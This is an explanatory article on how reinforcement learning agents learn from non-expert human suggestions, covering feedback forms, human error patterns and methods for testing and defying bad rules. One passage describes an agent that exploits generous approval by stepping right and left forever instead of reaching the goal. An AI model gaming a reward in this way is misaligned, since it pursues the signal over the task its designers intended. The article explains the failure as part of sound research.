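# Learning from non-expert suggestions in reinforcement learning: why they go wrong and how to test, filter and reweigh them

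## How people can steer a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error, without being told the right action. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play Go and video games and to control robots. It usually takes an enormous amount of practice. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) notes that learning one video game may take millions of training samples.

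People can shorten an agent's practice by making suggestions. A suggestion is any human input meant to steer learning, from a shouted "left!" to a written rule. Many of the people who could make suggestions are non-experts, meaning they lack specialist knowledge of the task, the agent's abilities or machine learning. Their suggestions may be very good, but may also be wrong.

### A small grid world

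In this example, an agent moves around a grid six cells wide and four cells high. It starts in the bottom-left corner, and the goal is the bottom-right corner. The four cells between those corners are lava. The agent gets +1 for reaching the goal, −200 for stepping into lava and 0 for everything else, as in a similar grid in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). An attempt, or episode, ends at the goal or in the lava.

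The agent's current cell is its state. Its actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. The reward just described is the task reward, which defines success and is separate from anything a person adds later. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

To compare policies, one adds up the rewards of an episode and counts later ones for less. This sum is the discounted return,

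G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first move and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Let γ be 0.9. The shortest safe route goes up one cell, right five and down one. The +1 arrives on the seventh move, so the return is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. A detour along the top row takes eleven moves and returns 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35. Both routes reach the goal, and only the discounting makes the short one better. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return from every state.

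The agent has no map, so it must estimate. Many agents keep a table of Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the estimated return for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, a standard algorithm from 1989, corrects one entry after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one based on r and s′. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the newer one. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value but occasionally takes a random one to explore.

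If every Q-value starts at zero and α is 0.5, the table contains only lava penalties until the agent first reaches the goal. Seven random moves trace the shortest route with a probability of 1 in 16,384. Longer routes work too, but on those that run along the second row, the agent risks falling into the lava at nearly every step. When it does reach the goal, the update raises only the entry for the final move down, from 0 to 0.5. On the next successful trip, the entry for the move before that rises to 0.225. Value spreads back one cell per trip, so the agent must walk the route seven times before the value of the first move rises above zero. This is manageable with twenty-four cells, but a robot arm with a camera, rewarded only when it has finished the job, faces the same difficulty with vastly more states.

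### What people can suggest, and where it goes

| Form of suggestion | Example in the grid world | Where it usually enters |
|---|---|---|
| Advice before an action | At the start: "go up" | The decision, or the policy |
| Verdict after an action | "Good", after a step right along the second row | The reward, the Q-values or the policy |
| Constraint | "Never move down when lava is below you" | The actions open to the agent |
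| Option (a reusable skill that runs for several steps) | "Keep going right until you hit the wall" | The actions open to the agent |
| Subgoal | "First get to the cell above the goal" | The reward, or the target of an option |
| New action | A diagonal step, which the designer had left out | The actions open to the agent |
| Shaping reward | +0.1 for each step towards the right-hand side | The reward |
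| Comparison of two behaviours | Of two recorded walks, the person prefers the shorter | A learned estimate of the reward |

Researchers have not settled on one list of feedback types. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) started from five types and refined its categories against 22 further papers, while *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) simulates and compares six. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) uses similar categories for agents built on language models, sorting what people give them into evaluation, correction, guidance and implicit signals.

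Where a person's advice enters the learning loop matters as much as its form. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) divides the loop into four stages: the reward, the value estimates it updates, the policy they determine, and the decision the policy produces. For example, a person might approve of moving right from the cell above the start, and the program would turn that approval into +1.

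If the program adds that number to the reward, the Q-value of the move rises to 0.5, and the next time the agent steps up from the start that earlier move gains 0.225. The approval spreads backwards exactly as the task reward does. A program can instead read the approval as an estimate of the worth of this one move, with no credit for the moves that led to it. Or it can leave rewards and Q-values alone and make "right" more probable in that cell, which is policy shaping: the verdict serves as evidence about which action is right. The lightest touch comes at the decision. The person says "right" just beforehand, the agent moves right, and the Q-values change only through whatever task reward follows. (The vocabulary is slippery. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) uses "policy shaping" both for this whole family of methods and for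 one member of it.)

A person's verdict differs from a reward, though both are numbers. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts recognizing this difference as the main theoretical contribution of research on human verdicts. Some methods drop the task reward. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, learns to predict a person's approval and picks the action with the highest predicted approval. How much an agent loses by ignoring the task reward depends on the task. In a robot experiment in *OHP-RL* (2026), an agent that learned to press a bell from human preferences alone, without the part of the algorithm that pursues the task reward, succeeded in only 34% of trials.

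Constraints, options and new actions instead change what the agent can choose from. Abel and colleagues enforce constraints by placing a program between the agent and its world. When the agent tries to step into lava, the program blocks the move, leaves the agent in its cell and gives it a penalty of 200 or more. Nothing in the agent's data shows that a person intervened, so the block and the penalty appear to be part of how the world works. *Discovery, Evaluation, and Exploration of Human Supplied Options and Constraints* (Rosalia, Tokadlı and colleagues, 2015) collected both options and constraints from people who played Pac-Man, turning their "should do" strategies into options and their "don't do" rules into sets of forbidden state–action pairs. People seem to be good at supplying options. *Learning Options through Human Interaction* (Subramanian, Isbell and Thomaz) found that human-supplied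 skills for Pac-Man and a simulated taxi beat skills from automated methods in both quality and computing time. New actions matter most where no designer could list every possibility, as with an agent whose actions are pieces of text, an example from *Where to Add Actions in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2017).

The forms also differ in how much they convey and how much work they take. "Wrong" rules out one move and leaves the agent to find a better one, whereas "go up" names the better one, provided that the person knows it. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) reports an experiment in which an agent taking spoken advice learned faster and from less instruction than one taking verdicts through policy shaping, and participants found it less frustrating. The two agents ran different algorithms, so timing alone may not explain the gap. *CueLearner* (2025)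 uses an intermediate form, in which the person says only how an action should change, for instance "further left". Comparisons take very little work. In work from 2017 that Zhang and colleagues describe, people watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, and the feedback needed could be as little as 1% of the number of actions the agent took.

In robotics, a person often takes direct control of the robot. *BEE* (2026) describes current systems in which an operator takes over in states where the robot tends to fail. This provides examples of recovery that the robot would rarely produce on its own. A takeover requires the person to perform the task, at least briefly. Most of the forms of guidance in the table do not, so someone who cannot perform the task may still be a useful teacher.

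### Expert in what?

Performing a task, judging a performance, and knowing how the learner works are separate kinds of expertise, and a person may have any one without the others.

The clearest evidence that people can judge a task without being able to perform it well comes from Deep TAMER, a 2018 version of TAMER that uses a deep neural network. Its developers had the human trainers attempt the task themselves, and the trained agent beat them. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this means the trainers' own skill did not limit the agent's. However, people can more easily see that one step was bad than whether the agent's whole policy has improved since their last round of feedback, and *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have given the second kind of judgement much less attention.

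Knowledge of the learner is harder to get. A person looking at the grid sees coloured cells, but the agent may receive only a pair of coordinates, so it cannot use the advice "keep away from the red". Abel and colleagues observe that a teacher cannot give the most informative advice without knowing what the agent already knows, how it explores, how it represents the world and how it learns. How much a teacher must know depends on the form of the advice. Najar and Chetouani point out that writing general if-then rules takes expertise about the task, the environment and the robot's sensors and motors. Advice about the present moment is far easier to give, but the agent must then work out where else it applies.

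Researchers have defined experts and non-experts in different ways. In *Shaping Mario with Human Advice*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015) counted advisers as experts if they knew the state space, which is the information about the game that the agent receives. Non-experts lacked this knowledge, and some had never encountered Mario. Advisers watched the first 5 of 100 episodes at full speed and pressed a key whenever they thought the agent had done something good. The cumulative score was 470 with no advice, 677 with non-expert advice and 774 with expert advice, and the two advised groups did not differ significantly. The result is encouraging for non-expert advice, but it is weak evidence that the two kinds of advice are equally useful. Each figure averages 21 runs, with standard errors of 60 and 47 for the advised groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gap of this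 size.

Rosalia and colleagues sorted their Pac-Man players by how well they played. On the full-sized board, options and constraints from the strong players produced significantly better agents than those from the weak players, and both groups' agents beat one that had only the basic moves. The strong players' input did about as well as options and constraints defined by the researchers. So playing skill mattered here, and expertise in machine learning brought no detectable advantage. Two games, two forms of suggestion and two learning methods are too few to rank the kinds of expertise. Still, a claim that "non-experts" helped or harmed an agent is hard to interpret without knowing which expertise they lacked.

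### Three measures of benefit

Whether a suggestion helped depends on what one counts. Taylor and Stone (2009) set out the usual measures in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, a survey of how experience in one task can speed up another, and they serve equally well for human suggestions. Three matter most:

- the average score over training, which corresponds to the area under the learning curve;
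- the number of episodes the agent needs to reach a chosen threshold;
- final performance, once learning has levelled off.

The same suggestion can speed up learning but lower the reward the agent ends up earning. Suppose a cautious person tells the grid-world agent to stay on the top row until it is above the goal, and the program enforces this rule throughout. The agent settles on the eleven-move route after 50 episodes and earns 0.35 per episode from then on. Without the rule, an agent takes 200 episodes to settle on the seven-move route, which earns 0.53 per episode. For simplicity, we count the reward as zero in every episode before an agent settles on its route, and ignore falls into lava.

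Whether the rule appears to help depends on how performance is measured. Over 300 episodes, the agent that follows it averages 0.29, against 0.18 without it. Over 1,000 episodes, it averages 0.33 against 0.43, and its final performance is clearly worse. The lines cross at about episode 490. The agent with the rule reaches a threshold of 0.3 four times as fast, but it never reaches 0.5.

Taylor and Stone warn that the average depends on when the experimenter stops, that the threshold can be arbitrary, and that final performance is hard to measure because it is often hard to tell whether an agent has finished learning. Where practice is expensive, learning speed may also matter more than final performance. None of the three measures accounts for the person's time.

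In robotics, early speed and final performance still conflict. According to *ReF-HIL* (2026), guidance that helps a robot early in training can hold it back later, when improving further means departing from what the human did.

### Before the first try

A new grid-world agent has a zero in every entry of its table. When the agent is in the starting square, one person suggests "up" and another suggests "right", which leads into the lava. The table doesn't favour either suggestion. If the agent can learn only from the task reward, it must try the suggestions to compare them, and it loses 200 points if it tries "right".

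The top-row rule is a harder problem because it brings the agent to the goal every time, so the task reward appears to support it. The agent can discover the rule's drawback only by spending some episodes breaking it, and the suggestion was supposed to save those episodes.

Harutyunyan and colleagues stress that human advice is not guaranteed to be good. Najar and Chetouani describe a framework for advice-taking machines from the early 1980s whose fifth and last step was to judge the value of the advice. They note that later systems have often merged this step with using the advice. The agent cannot tell in advance which suggestions are good, so the central question is whether it can find out with less effort than it would need to learn the task without advice.

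## How non-expert suggestions go wrong, and what they get right

A person who suggests "right" at the start of the grid world may have pressed the wrong key, or may believe the lava is floor. If the agent could ask again, someone who had pressed the wrong key would probably correct it, while someone who held the false belief would repeat the mistake. It therefore matters what kind of errors people make, as well as how many, because a remedy for one kind can be useless against another.

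| Structure of the error | Example in the grid world | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | The person now and then presses "bad" after a good move | Several verdicts on the same move |
| Error tied to certain states | The person takes one lava cell for floor | A separate estimate of trust for each part of the grid |
| Rule with exceptions | "Never move down" | Finding the exception and adding it to the rule |
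| Consistent reversal | The person has mixed up the "good" and "bad" keys | Flipping every verdict |
| Signal with another meaning | The person presses "good" to encourage the next move | A program that reads the signal as the person meant it |

Repetition reduces the effect of random mistakes. If a person judges moves correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three verdicts on one move is right 78% of the time, and the majority of eleven is right 92% of the time. In simulations for *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), agents learned the right behaviour from randomly corrupted yes/no verdicts as long as the error rate stayed below 50%, the point at which such verdicts carry no information. However, the simulated teacher commented on every step, which few people would do. People's mistakes may also not be independent.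 Cederborg, Grover and colleagues point out in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015) that someone who has misjudged a move once may be more likely to misjudge it again.

Errors tied to certain states don't average out. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (2020), give the example of a teacher who does not know how far a robot arm's joints can bend. Near the joints' limits, this teacher recommends efficient paths that the arm cannot safely follow, but the advice is sound everywhere else. High overall accuracy can hide such errors. Suppose someone mistakes the lava cell next to the start for floor, so going right first looks as short as going up first. This person is right about 18 of the 19 cells where the agent has to choose a move, but the agent starts every episode in the remaining cell and dies every time if it follows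 the advice.

A general rule can do more damage than a single piece of advice because the agent applies it in places the person never thought about. "Never move down" protects the agent in the four cells above the lava, but it also keeps the agent from reaching the goal, which it can enter safely only from above. Sensible-sounding rules can backfire in easy tasks too. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an agent playing the video game Kangaroo with no threats to avoid learned a near-optimal policy on its own. It learned clearly worse when given the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up", which the paper had introduced as expert advice.

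Yes/no verdicts from a teacher who is always wrong are as informative as verdicts from one who is always right, provided the agent treats them as reversed. Policy shaping allows for this through its trust parameter C, the assumed probability that a verdict is correct. C is 0 for a teacher who is always wrong, 0.5 for an uninformative one, and 1 for one who is always right. Setting C high for a teacher who is always wrong would mislead the agent.

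In the last row of the table, it is unclear whether the person made an error. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, with each clip's total reward shown above it. For some pairs, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring behaviour looked clumsy or indirect. These choices are mistakes when judged by the task reward, but they may equally well show that the task reward left out something people care about.

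### Reward as encouragement and guidance

The classic evidence that people and algorithms treat the same signal differently is a 2006 experiment by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. Eighteen people taught Sophie, a simulated robot that used Q-learning, to bake a cake in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. Participants could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and +1 at any time, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The experimenters told participants that they could send feedback but could not tell Sophie what to do. Participants were paid $5 to $10, depending on how well Sophie baked alone afterwards.

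Fifteen of the eighteen told Sophie what to do anyway, by rewarding the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf in front of her. She had done nothing to deserve praise, so the reward can only have meant "use this next". Q-learning doesn't treat rewards as advice about the next action, so it credits the reward to whatever Sophie did last. In the grid world, if a person presses "good" to urge the agent rightwards just after it has bumped into the left-hand wall, the agent learns to bump into the wall.

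Participants also gave mostly positive rewards (69.8% on average), and most already did so in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Some said in interviews that they expected her to learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people also gave up on punishment because Sophie did not visibly react to it.

Generous feedback is harmful if the agent treats approval as reward to maximise. Suppose a person gives +1 for every step right and never punishes a step left. Walking straight to the goal then earns a discounted return of 4.22, including the task reward. Going up and then stepping right and left forever earns 4.74, so the agent does better by never reaching the goal. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which using feedback as reward often produced such loops.

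Still, seventeen of the eighteen participants taught Sophie to bake the cake. They watched what their signals did and adapted. Many tried the object-specific rewards, noticed that these had no special effect (the algorithm ignored the object) and stopped using them. They gave more rewards per action as training went on because they realised that Sophie improved in jumps rather than at once. The participants rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, with a wide spread, so not all of them were newcomers.

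Recent work has removed the buttons to find out what people want to convey. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people recruited online six clips of robots learning, and asked after each clip how they would help. Three clips showed a cleaning robot and three showed an arm pushing a box of medicine. The 204 answers included verdicts, corrections and demonstrations, which existing algorithms can use. But people also wanted to give the robot a map, fit it with sensors, or remove some of the vases it kept breaking. Some would deliberately hold back once the robot was on the right track. Participants could not try out their ideas, so the study does not show how often they would be right.

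The same 34 people also estimated how much each robot had learned. Their estimates rose as the robots improved, and they correctly noticed that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the arm faster later (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025, *Can You See How I Learn?*). People were less reliable at judging what a robot was trying to do. In nine earlier interviews, observers inferred that an agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. Someone who believes this of the grid-world agent may well praise the detour along the top row.

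### The same move, praised and punished

Many algorithms assume that a person's feedback on a move depends only on the move. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, who trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow cell quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

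The researchers had programmed the dog's behavior, so it was not learning. It behaved badly, passably or well in the first two episodes, depending on the group, and passably in the third for everyone. All groups therefore judged the same first step in the third episode. People who had seen a bad dog gave it 9.8 on average, those who had seen a passable dog gave it −18.3, and those who had seen a good dog gave it −10.8. The first group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it when they thought the dog should have known better by then.

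A program that assumes fixed verdicts would put this down to noise. MacGlashan and colleagues instead model it with the advantage function,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where both terms refer to the agent's current policy: V(s) is the return it expects from state s if it carries on as usual, and Q(s, a) is the return if it first takes action a and then carries on as usual. The advantage says how much better the action is than the agent's habit. Take the cell above the start in the grid world, and the step up from there, which leads to a route two moves longer than the best one. An agent that already knows the shortest route expects 0.59 from this cell and gets 0.48 by stepping up, so the advantage is −0.11. Now take an agent that knows the way from everywhere else but, in this cell, always steps back down to the start. It shuttles between the two cells forever and expects 0, so the same step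 up has an advantage of +0.48.

The advantage also shrinks to zero as the agent adopts a good action, which fits the common observation that people praise less as training goes on. (They may also simply get tired.) An algorithm called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, builds on this idea by inserting the person's feedback f where other algorithms would use an estimate of the advantage:

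θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy π, α is again the learning rate, and the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more probable in state s. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If people's feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

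On a wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER, which treats feedback as a fixed target to predict, tended to forget behaviours it had learned. In one demonstration, the trainer gave many rewards in quick succession to teach the robot to stay put when it saw a ball, and later rewarded it just once for staying. The single reward lowered TAMER's prediction for that action, and the robot drove off. The trainer in these trials was one of the researchers, so the results aren't evidence about non-experts, but an untrained person could easily give rewards in the same way.

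*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from a real robot arm. Sixty people each supervised the arm as it placed coloured shapes into matching holes, and could grab it whenever they thought it was going wrong. Left alone, the arm would have succeeded in 25% of the 64 trials for half of the participants (the weak robot) and in 75% for the others (the good robot). People let 11.3% of the weak robot's failures pass but only 2.8% of the good robot's, although the researchers had expected them to trust the good robot and miss its mistakes. They also corrected the good robot needlessly in 9.8% of its successes, against 2.0% for the weak one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people gave the weak robot the benefit of the doubt and held the good one to a higher standard. A teacher's error rate can therefore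 change during training just because the learner improves.

### Equal knowledge, unequal accuracy

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to holding knowledge constant while changing the form of the suggestion. They used Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb the hill. The best policy is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving. The experimenters explained this solution beforehand to all twenty participants, who were students without experience of machine learning. Ten then judged the car's last action with a yes or no, and ten told it to go left or right next. Both groups had about half a second per step.

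*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that people gave directions on an average of 47.3% of the steps and were correct 94.9% of the time. They gave verdicts on an average of 26.9% of the steps and were correct 48.5% of the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Bignold and colleagues suspect that people gave their advice late. A direction that arrives one step late is usually still correct, because the best action in Mountain Car rarely changes from one step to the next. A late verdict is more likely to be wrong, because it gets applied to a different action, and an untrained agent chooses its actions almost at random. The locations of the errors fit this explanation, since wrong directions clustered in the middle of the valley, where the best action flips, while wrong verdicts occurred everywhere. People may also have been too generous, as 66.2%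 of their verdicts were positive even though usually only one of the agent's three actions was best.

The study had only ten people per group and one episode each, but the gap in accuracy is far too large to be chance. The gap in how often people gave advice is less certain. Its p-value was 0.11, and the researchers could call it significant only because they had set their threshold at 0.1146, the exact p-value of another of their results. The experiment also provides little evidence about harder tasks, where people would not know the solution and might find it much harder to name a good action than to recognise one. It does show that the same knowledge can produce nearly perfect suggestions or worthless ones, so non-experts have no single error rate.

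### Volunteers against a simulated teacher

Cederborg and colleagues asked whether policy shaping, previously tested only with a simulated teacher, would work with people. They recruited 26 volunteers on campus. Each played Pac-Man for five minutes, practised on one video, and then watched two five-minute videos of games on two smaller boards (board 2 and board 3). Pac-Man paused after every action so the volunteers could press one key for "correct action", another for "bad action", or neither.

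The simulated teacher judged the same moves. It had learned one policy that always won, and it approved of every action that matched this policy and disapproved of every action that did not. It gave no verdict on situations it had not encountered while learning. The researchers then gave each set of verdicts to a new Q-learning agent, which used them to choose its actions while playing 1,000 games. They set C to 0.7. The agent gained 500 points for a win and 10 for each food pellet, and lost 500 for a death and 1 for each time step. The figures below are average scores over all the games.

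| Source of the verdicts | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, without instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could have done better" | 459 | 410 |

The volunteers' verdicts raised the score twice as much as the simulated teacher's on board 2 and more than three times as much on board 3. Cederborg and colleagues had predicted the opposite. In the individual verdicts, they found that the simulated teacher rejected good moves because those moves belonged to a winning strategy other than its own. The same thing can happen in the grid world. From the left-hand end of the third row, an agent can reach the goal equally fast by going right first or down first. A simulated teacher whose policy goes right will mark "down" as bad, while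 a person would see that both are fine. The simulated teacher still helped because it was right in emergencies, where only one move escaped the ghost.

The volunteers' margin over the simulated teacher is less certain than the published confidence intervals suggest, which are about one point on board 2 and four on board 3. Those intervals rest on 780 training runs, thirty for each volunteer, and repeating runs with one person's verdicts doesn't show how another person would judge. The scores also measure only the speed of learning, since every agent eventually found an optimal policy. Most importantly, the simulated teacher approved of only some winning moves, and one that approved of all of them would have been harder to beat.

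### What silence means

The volunteers pressed neither key about 30% of the time. Silence might mean "fine", "not good enough" or "no idea", so Cederborg and colleagues tried to give it a definite meaning. After the first round, they told half of the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and that they should press "correct" only when sure the action was the best one. They told the other half that silence meant Pac-Man could have done better, and that they should press "bad" only for serious mistakes. Everyone then judged the same two videos again, mirrored so that they looked new.

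The first instruction removed most of the volunteers' advantage on board 2 and all of it on board 3, where the score fell from 413 to 371. The second instruction made almost no difference. This may be because the first instruction discouraged people from approving moves that were good but not certainly the best, and approving several good moves was what they had done better than the simulated teacher. Tiredness can't fully explain the result, because both groups were equally far into the session.

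How the agent interprets silence is a separate choice. Using the verdicts from the first round, the researchers found that agents learned faster if they counted silence as approval, even when the volunteers had just been told that silence meant disapproval. The quality of play in the videos explains this more simply than the idea that people approve when they say nothing. The videos showed the experimenters' own games, which were much better than random play. Even without human verdicts, an agent that took every move in them as good did better than one that took every move as bad.

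So the best way to interpret silence depends on how good the learner is. The rates that Wang and colleagues report imply that about a quarter of the weak robot's uncorrected trials were failures, compared with about 1% for the good robot. Their paper gives 4.1% and 7.1% for this share, which is hard to reconcile with the other rates and the number of trials. Counting silence as approval would have taught the weak robot to repeat many of its mistakes.

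Instructions can also improve people's suggestions, although, as with the Pac-Man volunteers, even a reasonable-sounding instruction can make them less useful. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in reinforcement learning from human feedback in which people compared pairs of clips. Researchers trained some people to choose the clip with the higher total reward and others to choose the clip in which the behaviour came closer to the best possible. The second group's choices led to near-optimal agents more often than untrained people's choices did, while the first group's choices led to comparatively poor agents.

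### How good a stand-in is a simulated teacher?

Researchers often treat a simulated teacher with perfect knowledge, called an oracle, as the upper limit for what advice can achieve. The Pac-Man result shows that this limit depends on how the oracle is built. It also depends on how many states the oracle advises on. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, an oracle that advised on every state beat a human adviser at every level of uncertainty attached to the advice. With no uncertainty, an oracle that advised on only 20% of the states was slightly ahead of a person advising on 10%, bringing the agent a total reward of 9,915 against 9,768. At an uncertainty of 0.4, the same oracle fell behind, with 5,216 against 6,121. The comparison involved a single person, so it shows only that a human adviser can sometimes beat such an oracle.

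Simulated teachers are an equally doubtful model of ordinary people. *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists at least seven ways in which human feedback varies, including accuracy, delay, availability and drift over time. Yet *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review which found that fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 were tested on people other than their authors. In the 2026 paper's own study, eight people often gave different ratings to behaviours with nearly the same total reward, but the simulated raters did not. A simulated teacher that errs at random at a fixed rate reproduces only the kind of error that repeated feedback can correct.

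## Testing proposed rules, skills and subgoals by their effect on learning

An agent's results might expose a bad rule that more questions would not, because someone who believes in the rule will repeat it if asked again. The direct approach is to train some agents with the suggestion and some without it, compare the task reward they collect, and keep the suggestion if it helps.

Subramanian and colleagues made such a comparison in 2011 with skills from ten volunteers. Each volunteer played Pac-Man or a taxi game and then proposed new buttons that would make winning easier. Everyone who played Pac-Man asked for "go to the closest food" and "avoid ghost". A program took 60 seconds to compute a Pac-Man policy from the proposed skills, compared with 600 seconds from the basic moves, but the policy scored 1,790 points instead of 1,890. The skills also saved computing time and reduced the reward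 somewhat in the taxi game. The Pac-Man score was lower partly because the agent could use only the proposed skills, and none of them covered eating a ghost.

Adding unhelpful skills alongside useful ones is less risky than adding constraints, because constraints take choices away. No amount of training makes up for a rule like "never move down" in the grid world. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), by contrast, two options unrelated to the task slowed an agent's learning in two dungeon games, but with enough training it caught up with agents without them. Duplicates of useful options made no significant difference.

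### Rules from strong and weak Pac-Man players

The Pac-Man experiment by Rosalia and colleagues tested constraints as well as options. The suggestions came from interviews that Tokadli and Feigh (2014) reported in *Option and constraint generation using Work Domain Analysis*. They charted how people familiar with the game understood it, from their goals down to their moves, then merged the best players' charts into one and the worst players' into another. The weak players only defended themselves, while the strong players also attacked, took more account of the situation and had more sophisticated constraints.

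Rosalia and colleagues built a Q-learning agent from each group's suggestions and trained it for 10,000 episodes, repeating the run 200 times. On the full-sized board, the strong players' suggestions produced the better agent.

The winning package nevertheless contained a harmful rule. The strong players had supplied two constraints, which were to avoid ghosts and to stay in a quadrant of the board until all its food was gone. The quadrant rule may be sensible for a person, who will break it when a ghost turns up, and the researchers had noticed that players didn't always follow their own constraints. But an agent that always obeyed the rule couldn't make such exceptions, and it did much worse.

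Testing a package of advice as a whole reveals little about the quality of each part. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) illustrates this with advice written by a language model for a task involving eight sub-skills, such as picking up a key and unlocking a door. The experimenters replaced some of the sub-skills with random actions and then trained agents on the damaged advice. The effect on learning speed depended on which sub-skill they had replaced, and replacing the search for a box did the most damage.

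### Why breaking a rule can beat dropping it

Rosalia and colleagues also let agents "defy" a constraint, leaving them free to choose a forbidden action with probability 1 − υ. They lowered υ steadily from 0.8 to 0 over the 10,000 episodes, so this probability rose from 20% to 100%.

Choosing the wrong constraint to defy led to very poor scores. An agent that obeyed the ghost rule and defied the quadrant rule did far better than one that obeyed both. Surprisingly, it also beat an agent that had only the ghost rule. So the quadrant rule was harmful when enforced throughout, but when the agent could break it, having the rule was better than not having it.

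The rule probably helped early and got in the way later. Take the grid-world rule "stay on the top row until you are above the goal". It keeps an untrained agent away from the lava and leads it to the goal quickly. After some successful trips, the agent has useful Q-values for every cell on that route, including the three cells above the goal. If it may then leave the top row, it only has to find a shortcut to one of those cells instead of finding the goal from scratch. An agent that never had the rule has to learn without those Q-values, and one that must always obey it can't use the shortcut.

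Work on restricted sets of actions supports this account. In *Mix&Match* (2018), agents in a 3D game world learned faster with only nine actions but ended up worse than agents with the full set. Agents that switched from the small set to the full one early in training got both the faster learning and the better final performance. Farquhar, Gustafson and colleagues (2019), in *Growing Action Spaces*, likewise sped up learning in the strategy game StarCraft by starting with few actions and adding more. Neither study used rules from non-experts, and Rosalia and colleagues did not test the explanation in Pac-Man. But the timing of their result fits it. The gap between the agent that defied the quadrant rule and the one that had dropped it became visible after about 4,000 episodes, when the first agent could break the rule about half the time.

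Rosalia and colleagues report a benefit of between 5.08 and 277.23 points (p < 0.05), so its size is uncertain. This range looks like a 95% confidence interval, which would make the average gain about 141 points and the p-value about 0.04. They made this comparison after seeing which combination of obeying and defying did best, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

Occasionally breaking a rule also produces evidence about it. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes agents that had to follow rules a program had extracted from their own behaviour. Wherever a rule applied, the program blocked every other action, and every 50 episodes it extracted the rules again from what the agent had done. In eight training runs, the program never withdrew a rule, because the agent never collected the experience that could have counted against one. Strictly enforcing a human's rule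 would also prevent the agent from collecting evidence against it, so that evidence would have to come from other agents trained without the rule.

### Finding the bad rule

An agent needs to know which rule to defy. Rosalia and colleagues propose an algorithm that takes two constraints and sorts them into one to obey and one to defy:

1. Create three groups of N agents. Give one group rule 1, another rule 2, and the last both rules.
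2. Let every agent play d episodes, starting with d = 1.
3. Compare each single-rule group with the group that has both rules, using a t-test, which shows whether a difference between two averages is larger than chance would easily produce.
4. If either test is not significant, increase d by one and start again.
5. If both tests are significant, decide which rule to defy and obey the other.
6. If d reaches a preset maximum, stop and defy both rules.

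Agents with rule 1 alone differ from agents with both rules only in lacking rule 2, so if they do better, rule 2 is harmful and is the one to defy in step 5. By the same reasoning, rule 1 is the one to defy if agents with rule 2 alone do better than agents with both. In Pac-Man, agents with only the ghost rule scored significantly better than agents with both rules, so the quadrant rule is the one to defy. This agrees with the defiance experiment.

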